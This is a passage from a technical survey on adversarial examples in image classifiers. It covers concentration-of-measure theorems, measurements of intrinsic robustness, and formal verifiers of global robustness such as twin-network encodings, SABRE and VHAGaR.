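where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius (the root mean square of its half-axes). The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. The second term covers the other directions, and is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough to reach the input. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions. In their simulation, it fell to about 50 for one that extended in all 3,072.

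Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions by both estimates. The search also had to move the noise images further when the dimension was lower. The average squared distance rose from near zero for the standard network to about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions. The pattern was the same when the search started from real images, though the distances were slightly shorter, and it also appeared in a smaller set of ImageNet networks. They show these relationships in plots and give no correlation coefficients.

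Some samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and these classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140.

### Does high dimension cause adversarial examples?

The experiments show that a standard network classifies some images that look like noise to people as cats or trucks with high confidence, and that a search reaches such images by making very small changes to random starting points. This is good evidence that the weakness extends far beyond the test images, but the claim that high dimension causes it has much weaker support.

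The toy model's distances are larger than those of real adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of about 7, while the attacks described earlier needed an average of about 0.15 on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Even changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of only 1.7. The formula is also inaccurate at full dimension, the end of the range that matters most. For the ellipsoids in the simulation, whose half-axes are between 6 and 30, it gives a squared distance of about 11 there, not 50.

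In the model, a set's distance from a random input depends on its size as well as its dimension. A ball with a radius of 1 extends in all 3,072 directions, but its average squared distance from a random input is still about 470, almost the same as for a single point. The participation ratio does not measure size, because shrinking all the samples towards their centre leaves it unchanged. The sets for the ten classes cannot overlap, because an input can have a probability above 90% for only one class, so on average each set fills at most a tenth of the space.

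Part of the result also comes from how the samples are made. A million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. Because that network is easy to perturb, the search hardly changes the noise before it stops, and the samples keep the dimension they started with. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, and the changes for one class share features, which lowers the ratio. A low ratio may therefore be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause.

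Strictly speaking, if a network has any inputs above the 90% threshold, the set of those inputs has the full 3,072 dimensions. The network's probabilities change continuously, so an input above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any allowed direction. The estimates describe how the samples spread out, which depends on the search and the threshold.

The 90% threshold makes the comparison between networks uneven because that probability is ordinary for a standard network but extreme for a robust one. Standard networks often give real images a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give correctly classified images 60% to 70%. Dividing a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would shrink the set of inputs that reach the threshold without changing the robust accuracy.

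The correlation across the 18 networks may instead arise because adversarial training independently raises robust accuracy and lowers the dimension. One network in the study fits the causal claim poorly because it had 43% robust accuracy even though its participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs and at least 1,397 for every class. A network can evidently become much more robust while the measured dimension stays high.

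A direct test would be to lower the dimension without training on attacks, then measure whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues did not try this. None of their 18 networks had been trained to have a low dimension, so they compared networks that already differed in robustness.

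## Theory: how error rates limit distances to errors

Several theorems, most of them from 2018, use a property of the whole classifier, usually its error rate on random inputs, to derive an upper limit on how far a typical input can be from an error. These limits apply to most inputs, whereas the earlier argument showed only that every useful classifier has some inputs on its decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had given such limits for certain families of classifiers. The later theorems hold for every classifier but make assumptions about the data. Distances in this section are in l2 unless stated otherwise.

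### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a task whose data can be described exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, drawn at random from one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the input is on.

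A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. It was then attacked with a form of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the right label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

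A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be close to so many points. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a suitable rotation of the input z, it answers "outer sphere" when

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient a lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, the network had most of its coefficients outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. At a random point, no single coordinate is large enough to determine the weighted sum, so the sum depends on the average of the coefficients, which was about right. An error requires a point whose largest coordinates are the ones with the worst coefficients. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but an attack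 can search for one.

With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution. But after Gilmer and colleagues trained a perfect network for 1,000 more steps, the attack found errors in it. The extra training had lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

### Why the errors cannot all be far away

Suppose a classifier mislabels a fixed share of the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues use a known geometric theorem to show that the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut.

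On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, where the centre has height 0 and the pole has height 1. Most of the sphere is far from it. In n dimensions, the squares of n coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n. The height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with this standard deviation. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so in 500 dimensions the cap starts at a height of

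2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10.

The average point has a height of zero, so the average distance to the cap is also about 0.10. No classifier with a 1% error rate on the inner sphere can have a larger average distance to its errors. For an error rate μ, the limit is about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, which rises very slowly as μ falls. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

To compare real networks with this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and measured their error rates and distances to errors at several stages of training. The average distance was always close to the limit for the network's error rate, even for a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The network with an average distance of 0.18 was too accurate for its error rate to be measured. At an error rate of one in ten million,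 the limit would be 0.23, so its errors were somewhat closer than they had to be.

As with linear classifiers, random noise would not reveal these errors. A random step of length 0.11 typically changes the height by only about 0.005, far less than the 0.10 needed to reach an error from height 0. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) conclude in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that adding random noise during training or testing is an inefficient way to remove or detect adversarial examples.

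Even a small error rate makes a classifier fragile on these data, but the limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that a classifier can separate the two spheres by measuring the input's length and putting the boundary at 1.15. This classifier makes no errors on either sphere, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer.

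### Isoperimetry in plain words

The oldest isoperimetric theorem is that a ball has the smallest surface area of all bodies with the same volume. So if bodies of equal volume all expand outwards by the same small distance, the ball gains the least volume. Similarly, among regions of equal area on the surface of a sphere, a cap gains the least area.

Expanding a classifier's error set by ε gives the set of all inputs within ε of an error. This larger set's share of the data is the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors with changes of size at most ε. For a given error rate, isoperimetry gives the smallest value this share can have.

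In high dimensions, even the slowest-growing shape grows fast. If half of an ordinary sphere swells by 0.1, it covers 55% of the sphere. In n dimensions, according to a formula in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, it covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 500, that is 94.8% at a distance of 0.1 and 99.997% at 0.2. Every set with half of the probability is close to almost every other point, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure.

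Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a limit for any data that concentrate in this way. Let c(b) be the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the data. If a classifier's error rate is above c(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that at least half of the inputs are more than b away from every error. Expanding this set to include every point within b of it leaves out at most c(b) of the data. This is less than the error rate, so the expanded set must contain an error, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and expanding that set by a further distance b′ leaves out at most c(b′) of the data.

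The theorem covers many kinds of data, including any list of n independent random entries with distance measured in l0. For 784 independent pixels and an error rate of 1%, the underlying inequality implies that at least half of all inputs are within 65 changed pixels of an error, and at least 99% are within 85. These numbers don't apply to MNIST, because neighbouring pixels in real digits are strongly related.

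### Limits that do not depend on the error rate

Shafahi and colleagues treat an image as a point in a cube, with one dimension per pixel value. They assume that no class is packed too tightly into a small part of the cube. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

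1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at least 99.97% of its images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. That distance is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 28 for MNIST-sized images. But real classes are far from evenly spread. If each of the 784 pixels could vary over only a tenth of its range, U would be 10⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would give no information for distances below about 17.

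The same formula applies in l-infinity but is much weaker there. At a budget of 0.1, it gives a negative probability even for an evenly spread class. A better proof would not help much, because Shafahi and colleagues report that some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly as the formula allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether more pixels make images harder to protect. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a square block of b × b copies multiplies the length of every digit by b. They prove that the unavoidable distances grow by the same factor, so the ratio of distance to length does not change. In experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack than classifiers for 56-by-56 digits, although the inputs have nearly the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). They attribute at least part of this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which makes U smaller.

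Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a smooth generator produces the images from d random numbers, each normally distributed. Smooth means that changing the list of random numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images with a robustness radius of at most η is at least

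1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, at least 83% of images are within a distance of 2L of a label change. With L = 1 and d = 100, a typical image has length 10, so this distance is a fifth of its length. With d = 10,000, the typical length is 100 and the distance is a fiftieth of it. The same reasoning shows that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many small perturbations, which is one explanation for why attacks transfer between networks.

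This theorem also applies to perfect classifiers. When a perfect classifier's label changes, the correct label changes too, so the theorem limits the distance to a decision boundary, not necessarily to an error.

### Do real images concentrate enough?

The main objection is that real images may not meet these assumptions. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by finding the direction in which the digits vary most and making a cut across it, so that 1% of digits lay beyond the cut. If those digits were a classifier's errors, the average distance to an error would be 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, they measured an average distance of 1.3. So on MNIST, an error rate of about 1% does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice. A sphere is equally wide in every direction, but digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so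 a cut across a direction in which they vary widely can leave most of them far from the errors beyond it.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched more broadly for hypothetical error sets that grow slowly. For l-infinity, they covered dense clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For l2, they used a collection of balls as the error set. They then counted the test images within the perturbation budget of an error. If a set with a given error rate grows to cover 29% of images, concentration alone cannot force more than about 29% of images to be vulnerable at that error rate. The table compares these sets with robust networks of the time.

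| Images and budget | Hypothetical errors | Within budget of one | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

In the first row, concentration could account for most of the network's vulnerability. In the other two it cannot.

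*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used flat cuts, like the one Gilmer and colleagues made on MNIST, to estimate the share of images that could remain safe despite some ordinary error. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised the estimate from about 82% to above 93%. The leading network on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of about 74%, with an ordinary error rate of 6%, so concentration explains only a small part of its failures.

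Fawzi and colleagues' limit is also far above the distances that attacks find. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, their theorem implies that at least a quarter of images have a radius of no more than 10% of their length. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the limit was 500 and 50 times larger, respectively. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used generators that take the class into account and again found a large gap between the theoretical limit and the best networks.

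One reply, which both groups who measured concentration acknowledge, is that a slow-growing set of errors may exist without any trainable classifier having its errors there. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, add that the estimates ignore labels. They found that the images leading networks misclassify tend to have much more uncertain labels than randomly chosen images. Requiring the hypothetical errors to have this property leaves fewer possible sets, so the share of images that must be vulnerable cannot fall. This makes the limit more realistic, but it still does not show that small perturbations are inevitable.

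Shafahi and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. Such hardness offers no protection in some concentrated spaces, because *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find nearby errors there in polynomial time.

### Human vision as a counterexample

People make some mistakes when they label images, but tiny perturbations do not seem to change the labels they give. If natural images were as concentrated as points on a high-dimensional sphere, these could not both be true. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem applies to any way of assigning labels, including a person's. They conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images.

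The limits for the generators tested, which had 100 random inputs, are large enough to be compatible with human robustness. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 10% of an image's length. A generator that switches between separate functions for each class is not smooth in the paper's sense, and may describe natural images better.

The evidence that people are robust is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so nobody has run a white-box attack on one, and the absence of known perturbations does not establish a robustness radius. Still, the human example and the measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 both suggest that networks are much more fragile than the data require.

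### Random and trained networks

Other theorems derive small perturbations from properties of the network instead of the data. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that, for most ReLU networks with random weights and layers that get narrower, most inputs have a label-changing perturbation that gradient descent can find. Its length is 1/√d of the input's, up to a constant factor. In 2021 Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks with more hidden units than input dimensions, and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find the perturbation.

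A rough calculation shows where the factor 1/√d comes from. An input with d values of typical size 1 has length about √d. Suppose each of k hidden units has a random weight vector of length 1, and the score is the sum of the units' outputs, with random signs, divided by √k. Each unit receives a value of typical size 1 and is on about half the time, so the score is typically about 0.7. The gradient combines the weights of the units that are on, and its length is also about 0.7. As with a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the gradient, here about 1. For a CIFAR-sized input, this is less than 2% of the input's length. The hard part of a proof is showing that the gradient hardly changes over such a short step, even though some units switch on or off.

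Random weights model a network before training, so these theorems do not directly apply to a trained classifier. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, analysed infinitely wide networks after training on two concentric spheres. In earlier experiments, Nagarajan and Kolter had found that ordinary networks trained on this task did well on new random points, but mislabelled all the training points when each was moved straight to the other sphere.

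A ReLU network without offsets fails because multiplying the input by 1.3 also multiplies the score by 1.3, so the sign stays the same even though the correct label changes. Bachmann and colleagues show that the failure persists unless the output layer's offset is large enough. A design choice caused these errors, and a different network could have classified the same data without them.

### From a typical distance to one input or one network

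A limit on the average distance does not limit the distance at a particular input. If a classifier's errors form a 1% cap on the 500-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is 0.10, but the point opposite the centre of the cap is 1.49 from the nearest error. Such points are extremely rare, but the theorem does not show whether a given input is one of them.

The theorems also set no lower limit on the average distance to an error. If the same 1% of errors formed a thin band around the sphere's equator, the average distance would fall from 0.10 to about 0.04. Many thinner bands with the same total area could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Two networks with equal error rates can therefore have very different typical radii, and a low error rate is not evidence of a large radius.

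On the spheres, distances to errors from single inputs can limit the error rate of the whole classifier. If the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at least 0.2, the error rate there is at most about one in 250,000. An analyst could support such a claim by certifying a random sample of points. A single certificate with a radius of 0.2 would be useless, because it covers less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ of the sphere. The inference depends on knowing exactly how the data are distributed, and nobody knows this for photographs. It also limits only how common errors are. The ReLU network that made no errors on 20 million random points still had errors close to typical points on the inner sphere.

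## Proofs over a whole input domain

Single-image proofs cannot cover a whole domain in practice because there are too many neighbourhoods to check. A verifier can instead leave the image unspecified and search the entire domain for a pair of nearby inputs that breaks the chosen property. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every input in the domain.

### Two copies of the same network

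When a verifier checks one image, the only unknown input is the perturbed image. When it checks a domain, the original image is unknown too. Katz and colleagues therefore write the network's constraints down twice, once with x as the input and once with x′, and add three conditions:

- Both inputs lie in the domain.
- No entry of x′ differs from the same entry of x by more than ε.
- At least one class score differs between the two copies by β or more.

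Any solution is a pair of nearby inputs for which some score differs by β or more. If there is no solution, every score changes by less than β between nearby inputs anywhere in the domain. To check a different property, such as an unchanged label, the verifier replaces the third condition.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, use a small example network that also shows why this check is expensive. It has two inputs, u and v, each between −1 and 1, and three units:

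a = max(0, u + 0.5v), b = max(0, v − 0.5u), s = max(0, a − b).

If each input changes by at most 0.1 from the single input (0.5, 0.5), all three units stay on, so the output s equals 1.5u − 0.5v and can change by at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The verifier has only one case to check. Over the whole domain, the same input changes still change s by at most 0.2, but each unit can be on or off in each of the two copies of the network, so the verifier has six undecided units and up to 64 combinations to consider.

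Katz and colleagues give the same two reasons for the extra computation. Over a large domain, the verifier can fix far fewer units as on or off, and the second copy doubles the number of variables and units. If n units are undecided in each copy, there are up to 2²ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ. In 2017, their program Reluplex could check networks of several hundred units when the inputs were limited to the area around one image, but only networks of a few dozen units over a whole domain.

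They pointed out that several machines could each check a different part of the domain, though this helps less with images than with networks that have only a few inputs. For now, they recommended limiting score changes around single inputs. Even then, their slowest check on a 300-unit network took more than ten hours on one machine and two and a half hours on five.

### Tracking the difference between the copies

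Katz and colleagues' encoding links only the inputs and outputs of the two copies, which makes approximate bounds very loose. In the small example, a and b each lie between 0 and 1.5, so s lies in the same range in both copies. From these ranges alone, s could change by 1.5, 7.5 times the true maximum.

Wang and colleagues add a variable for the difference between each unit's two copies, which they call interleaving. Since u and v each change by at most 0.1, the input of each of the first two units changes by at most 0.15. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so a and b also change by at most 0.15 each, and s by at most 0.3. The bound is now only 1.5 times the true value.

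In larger networks, they replace the exact rule for each difference with straight lines. If a unit's input changes by d, its output changes by some amount D between 0 and d. When d can be anything from −0.15 to 0.15, D satisfies

0.5d − 0.075 ≤ D ≤ 0.5d + 0.075.

These limits are linear, so the solver does not need to split the unit into cases. The method also works through the network in blocks of two or three layers, and keeps the exact on/off rule for a limited number of units where the linear limits are least accurate.

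The table compares it with Reluplex and with an exact mixed-integer program for two copies of the network. The smaller networks predict the fuel consumption of cars, and their inputs can change by up to 0.001. The last network classifies MNIST digits, and each pixel can change by up to 2/255. The row for this network covers one of its ten scores.

| Units | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Interleaved copies | Largest output change | Certified limit |
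|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.058 | 0.066 |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 seconds | 1 second | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 seconds | at least 0.045 | 0.073 |
| 5,824 | not feasible | not feasible | 3.5 hours | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

For the two largest networks, the "at least" figures come from attacks on images or records in the dataset. The certified limit for the MNIST network is almost three times the change the attack found, and the true maximum could be anywhere between the two. If all ten scores had a limit of about 1.5, only digits with a margin above about 3 would be guaranteed to keep their labels. Wang and colleagues do not report how many digits have such a margin.

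A limit on the output is more directly useful when the output is a measurement. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another car, using a camera and a small network to estimate the distance between them. They proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's own error was at most 0.0730, so the total error is at most 0.1298, which is within the 0.14 limit for the controller to stay safe. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with attacked images, the error never exceeded 0.14. With changes of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

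The largest error on a set of recorded images is 0.0730, but this is not a proven maximum. The proof covers the perturbation's effect on every image in the domain, but the safety argument as a whole still depends on a sample.

### Splitting on the difference

Fukuda and colleagues published a way to tighten these bounds in August 2026. Their program, SABRE, uses branch and bound. Earlier verifiers split on whether a unit is on or off, but SABRE splits on whether the unit's input is larger in one copy or the other. When the input change d is 0, the formula above still allows D to be anywhere from −0.075 to 0.075, although its true value is 0. Once the verifier assumes that d is positive, it can use the limits 0 ≤ D ≤ d, which remove this error.

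The method is incomplete because knowing the sign of d does not determine whether the unit is on. It may fail to prove some true properties even after every possible split.

SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier program that computes bounds without splitting, and then works on the queries RaVeN leaves undecided. The last column of the table counts the queries that either program settled.

| Networks | Units | Inputs covered | Time limit per query | Settled |
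|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 305 | the benchmark's operating ranges | 7 minutes | 109 of 230 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | close to one image | 10 minutes | 85 of 156 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | close to one image | 10 minutes | 50 of 156 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | close to one image | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 33 of 158 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | close to one image | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 42 of 117 |

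RaVeN alone settled 115 of the 817 queries, and splitting settled another 204. Splitting on the difference did better than splitting on single units for every set except CIFAR-10, where it settled 23 further queries and the best alternative settled 31. Its CIFAR-10 results were worst when the two inputs could differ by only one brightness level, which Fukuda and colleagues explain by noting that the differences inside the network are already small in that case, so a split helps little.

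These networks are much larger than the ones Katz and colleagues could handle, but for images the domain is tiny. Fukuda and colleagues call the property global robustness because both inputs can vary. However, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, both must stay within 2 to 12 brightness levels of one chosen image, so a proof covers all pairs of inputs in that neighbourhood and no other images. Only the collision-avoidance queries cover a range of inputs that the network would receive in use.

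### Checking labels instead of scores

Two groups have built verifiers for the confidence-based definitions, which require the label to stay the same wherever the network is confident enough. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues encoded two copies of a network in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their definition uses probabilities, which a network computes from its scores with softmax, an exponential formula. Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so they replaced softmax with an approximation with 35 straight segments.

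The approximation is very close for two classes, but for ten classes the error formula allows it to be about 25% when the true probability is 75%. A guarantee for a ten-class network therefore needs a much stricter proof.

They tested four networks with up to 50 units on tables of personal data, such as credit records. For the credit network, the verifier found counterexamples at probability thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%. It proved the other three robust at all thresholds above 50%, taking at most 50 seconds per query. That result may be weak evidence of robustness. If gradual changes to the inputs can flip a two-class network's label, some inputs next to the boundary have a probability just above 50%, and the property fails there. Networks that pass at such a low threshold probably hardly react to gradual changes.

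Some queries took much longer. On a network that predicts reoffending, Athavale and colleagues asked whether changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could change a prediction to which the network gave a probability above 99.9%. Proving that it could not took nearly three hours. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues wrote that verifiers of this kind were limited to networks with tens of units, compared with thousands for single-input verifiers, and presented a faster method.

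### VHAGaR: the most confident image that can still change

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR for image classifiers. For a given class and perturbation, it looks for the smallest margin above which the perturbation never changes the label. This threshold is hard to compute directly, because the condition has to hold for every image. They turn the problem around and search for the most confident image that the perturbation can still change:

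maximise margin(x), over all images x of class c and all allowed perturbations, such that the perturbed image gets the target label.

The search gives a threshold margin above which no image can be changed to the target label. The search is a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network, one for x and one for the perturbed image.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the threshold and narrows the gap between them as it runs. If someone stops it when the bounds are 8 and 10, every image of the class with a margin above 10 is safe from this change of label, and the solver has found an image with a margin of 8 that is not. It is still unknown whether all images with margins between 8 and 10 are safe.

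VHAGaR supports seven kinds of perturbation:

- l-infinity changes, in which every pixel can change separately up to a limit
- brightness, which adds the same amount to every pixel
- contrast, which multiplies every pixel by the same factor
- occlusion, which turns a square black
- patches, in which the pixels of one square can change separately up to a limit
- translation, which shifts the image
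- rotation, by one fixed angle per run.

Many of these perturbations create dependencies between the two copies, leaving some parts equal or in a known order. For example, suppose one corner pixel of a 4-by-4 image is turned black, and the first layer has four units that each receive part of the image as input. Three of the units do not receive the corner pixel, so each has the same output and on/off state in both copies. The verifier needs one on/off variable for each of these three units instead of two.

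The fourth unit's weight on the corner is positive, so the unit's output in the perturbed copy is at most its output in the original. VHAGaR propagates such relations to the next layer, where a negative weight reverses the order. If the weights do not determine the order, VHAGaR may solve a small extra optimisation problem for that pair of units.

An ordinary attack starts from a given image, but VHAGaR's solver has to find the image as well as the perturbation. VHAGaR starts from up to 10,000 inputs, chosen from dataset images and random noise to cover a wide range of margins. It then uses PGD to change the inputs and their perturbations together, raising each input's margin while pushing its perturbed version towards the target label.

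The highest margin among the successful inputs becomes the solver's first lower bound, which lets it skip every case that can only lead to lower margins. The attack also provides hints. If a unit is on in more than 95% of the successful inputs, the solver first assumes it is on. A wrong hint slows the solver but cannot make the result false.

In one test on an MNIST network, the perturbation blackened a 3-by-3 square at the centre of the image. The threshold was the highest confidence with which the network could label an image "2" and still change its answer to "3" after this perturbation. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit. Without the dependencies and the attack, the same program still had a gap of 10.1 between its bounds, and Marabou had a gap of 86.6. Sampling images gave a threshold about a third of the exact value.

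Most of VHAGaR's speedup came from the dependencies. Across several perturbations, it was 78.6 times faster than the plain two-copy program, but only 1.7 times faster than a version that used the dependencies without the attack.

### How much the guarantees cover

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on six networks of between 20 and 2,077 units for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, apparently in units of the networks' scores. The highest margin any of the networks could produce was about 147, so Marabou's average gap was wider than the whole range of possible margins. The researchers had adapted Marabou to this task with a binary search, and a version designed for the task might do better.

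VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times higher than those from sampling 70,000 dataset images and 25.6 times higher than those from random inputs. Someone who relied on the dataset would therefore have thought the guarantee began at a much lower margin than it does.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over pairs of classes. Each margin is a percentage of the highest margin the network can give any input of the class.

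| Network and perturbation | VHAGaR's bounds on the threshold | Time | Lower bound from dataset images | Highest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 units, adversarially trained; every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 minutes | 42% | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 units; every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 minutes | 12% | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 units; black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0.8 minutes | 0% | 30% |
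| MNIST, 550 units; rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% | 1.6 minutes | 11% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 units; every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 minutes | 12% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 units; black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 15–18% | 26 minutes | 3% | 43% |

The last column shows whether a guarantee is useful for real images. In the fifth row, it covers every digit with a margin above 25%, and real digits have margins of up to 42%. In the first row, it covers only margins above 81%, but the highest margin in the dataset is 73%, so on average the proof is correct but covers none of the dataset's digits. Over all tests, VHAGaR's upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest margin in the dataset, so a typical guarantee covers only the most confidently labelled images.

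The number of units does not determine the running time. With every pixel free to change by up to 0.05, the proof took five minutes for the network with 2,077 units but did not finish within the time limit for the one with 550. Proofs are usually easier when the change is a black square in a corner, because most pixels are the same in both inputs.

### Should noise count?

Of the images whose classification a perturbation can change, the one classified most confidently may look like static to a person. Critics can fairly object that such an image should not decide whether a classifier passes, since nobody will ever show it to the classifier. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had no formal description of meaningful images, and they reply that a guarantee for every input includes the meaningful ones.

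The reply works for the upper bound, because if no input with a margin above 25% can change its label, no real digit with such a margin can either. It does not work for the lower bound, because a counterexample made of noise does not show that any real image is at risk. The dataset provides a better lower bound for real images, since some real digits with a margin of about 12% change their label (fifth row of the table). The threshold for meaningful images therefore lies between about 12% and 25%.

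For the 10-degree rotation, the same reasoning gives a range from 11% to 81%. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call such high thresholds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive. Noise may well be the cause, but their experiments do not separate its effect from the effect of unusual digits missing from the dataset.

Designers who want to exclude noise can check only the neighbourhoods of a test set, but they lose the guarantee for new images. They can also narrow the domain with simple rules. In the car simulation, Wang and colleagues gave each pixel its own lower and upper limit. This box still contains a lot of noise, but less than the full range of pixel values, and the system can check whether each camera image lies inside it.

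### Claims in standards and aviation

In August 2023, ISO/IEC (2023) published standard 24029-2 on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. Its chapter on robustness assessment introduces the notion of a domain, and then four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The chapter has no separate headings for local and global robustness, so the stated domain has to make clear which one a proof supports.

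A draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This definition requires a stated perturbation but not a stated set of inputs, so a proof about either one photograph or every possible image could fit it. For a useful classifier, a proof about every image also needs a confidence threshold or some other exception near the decision boundary.

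*IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), a joint project of the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the aerospace manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examined these formal methods as a way to assess the robustness of machine-learning models. It concluded that the tools need further development before they scale to practical applications, and called for more research on models with many inputs, which include image classifiers.

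## Networks that certify or reject each input as it arrives

A system can certify each new image when it arrives, returning a label only if it can prove that no change up to a chosen size would alter that label. Otherwise it gives no answer or passes the image to a person. The system checks each image because certificates for test images do not cover new ones, and proofs over a whole domain are slow and may apply to few real images.

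Complete verifiers and randomised smoothing are usually too slow to certify or reject each input as it arrives. With a Lipschitz constant that holds for every input, one forward pass is enough.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose that changing an image by an l2 distance s never moves the network's list of class scores by more than L·s, also measured in l2. Brau and colleagues state the resulting theorem: no perturbation shorter than

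margin(x) / (L·√2)

changes the label.

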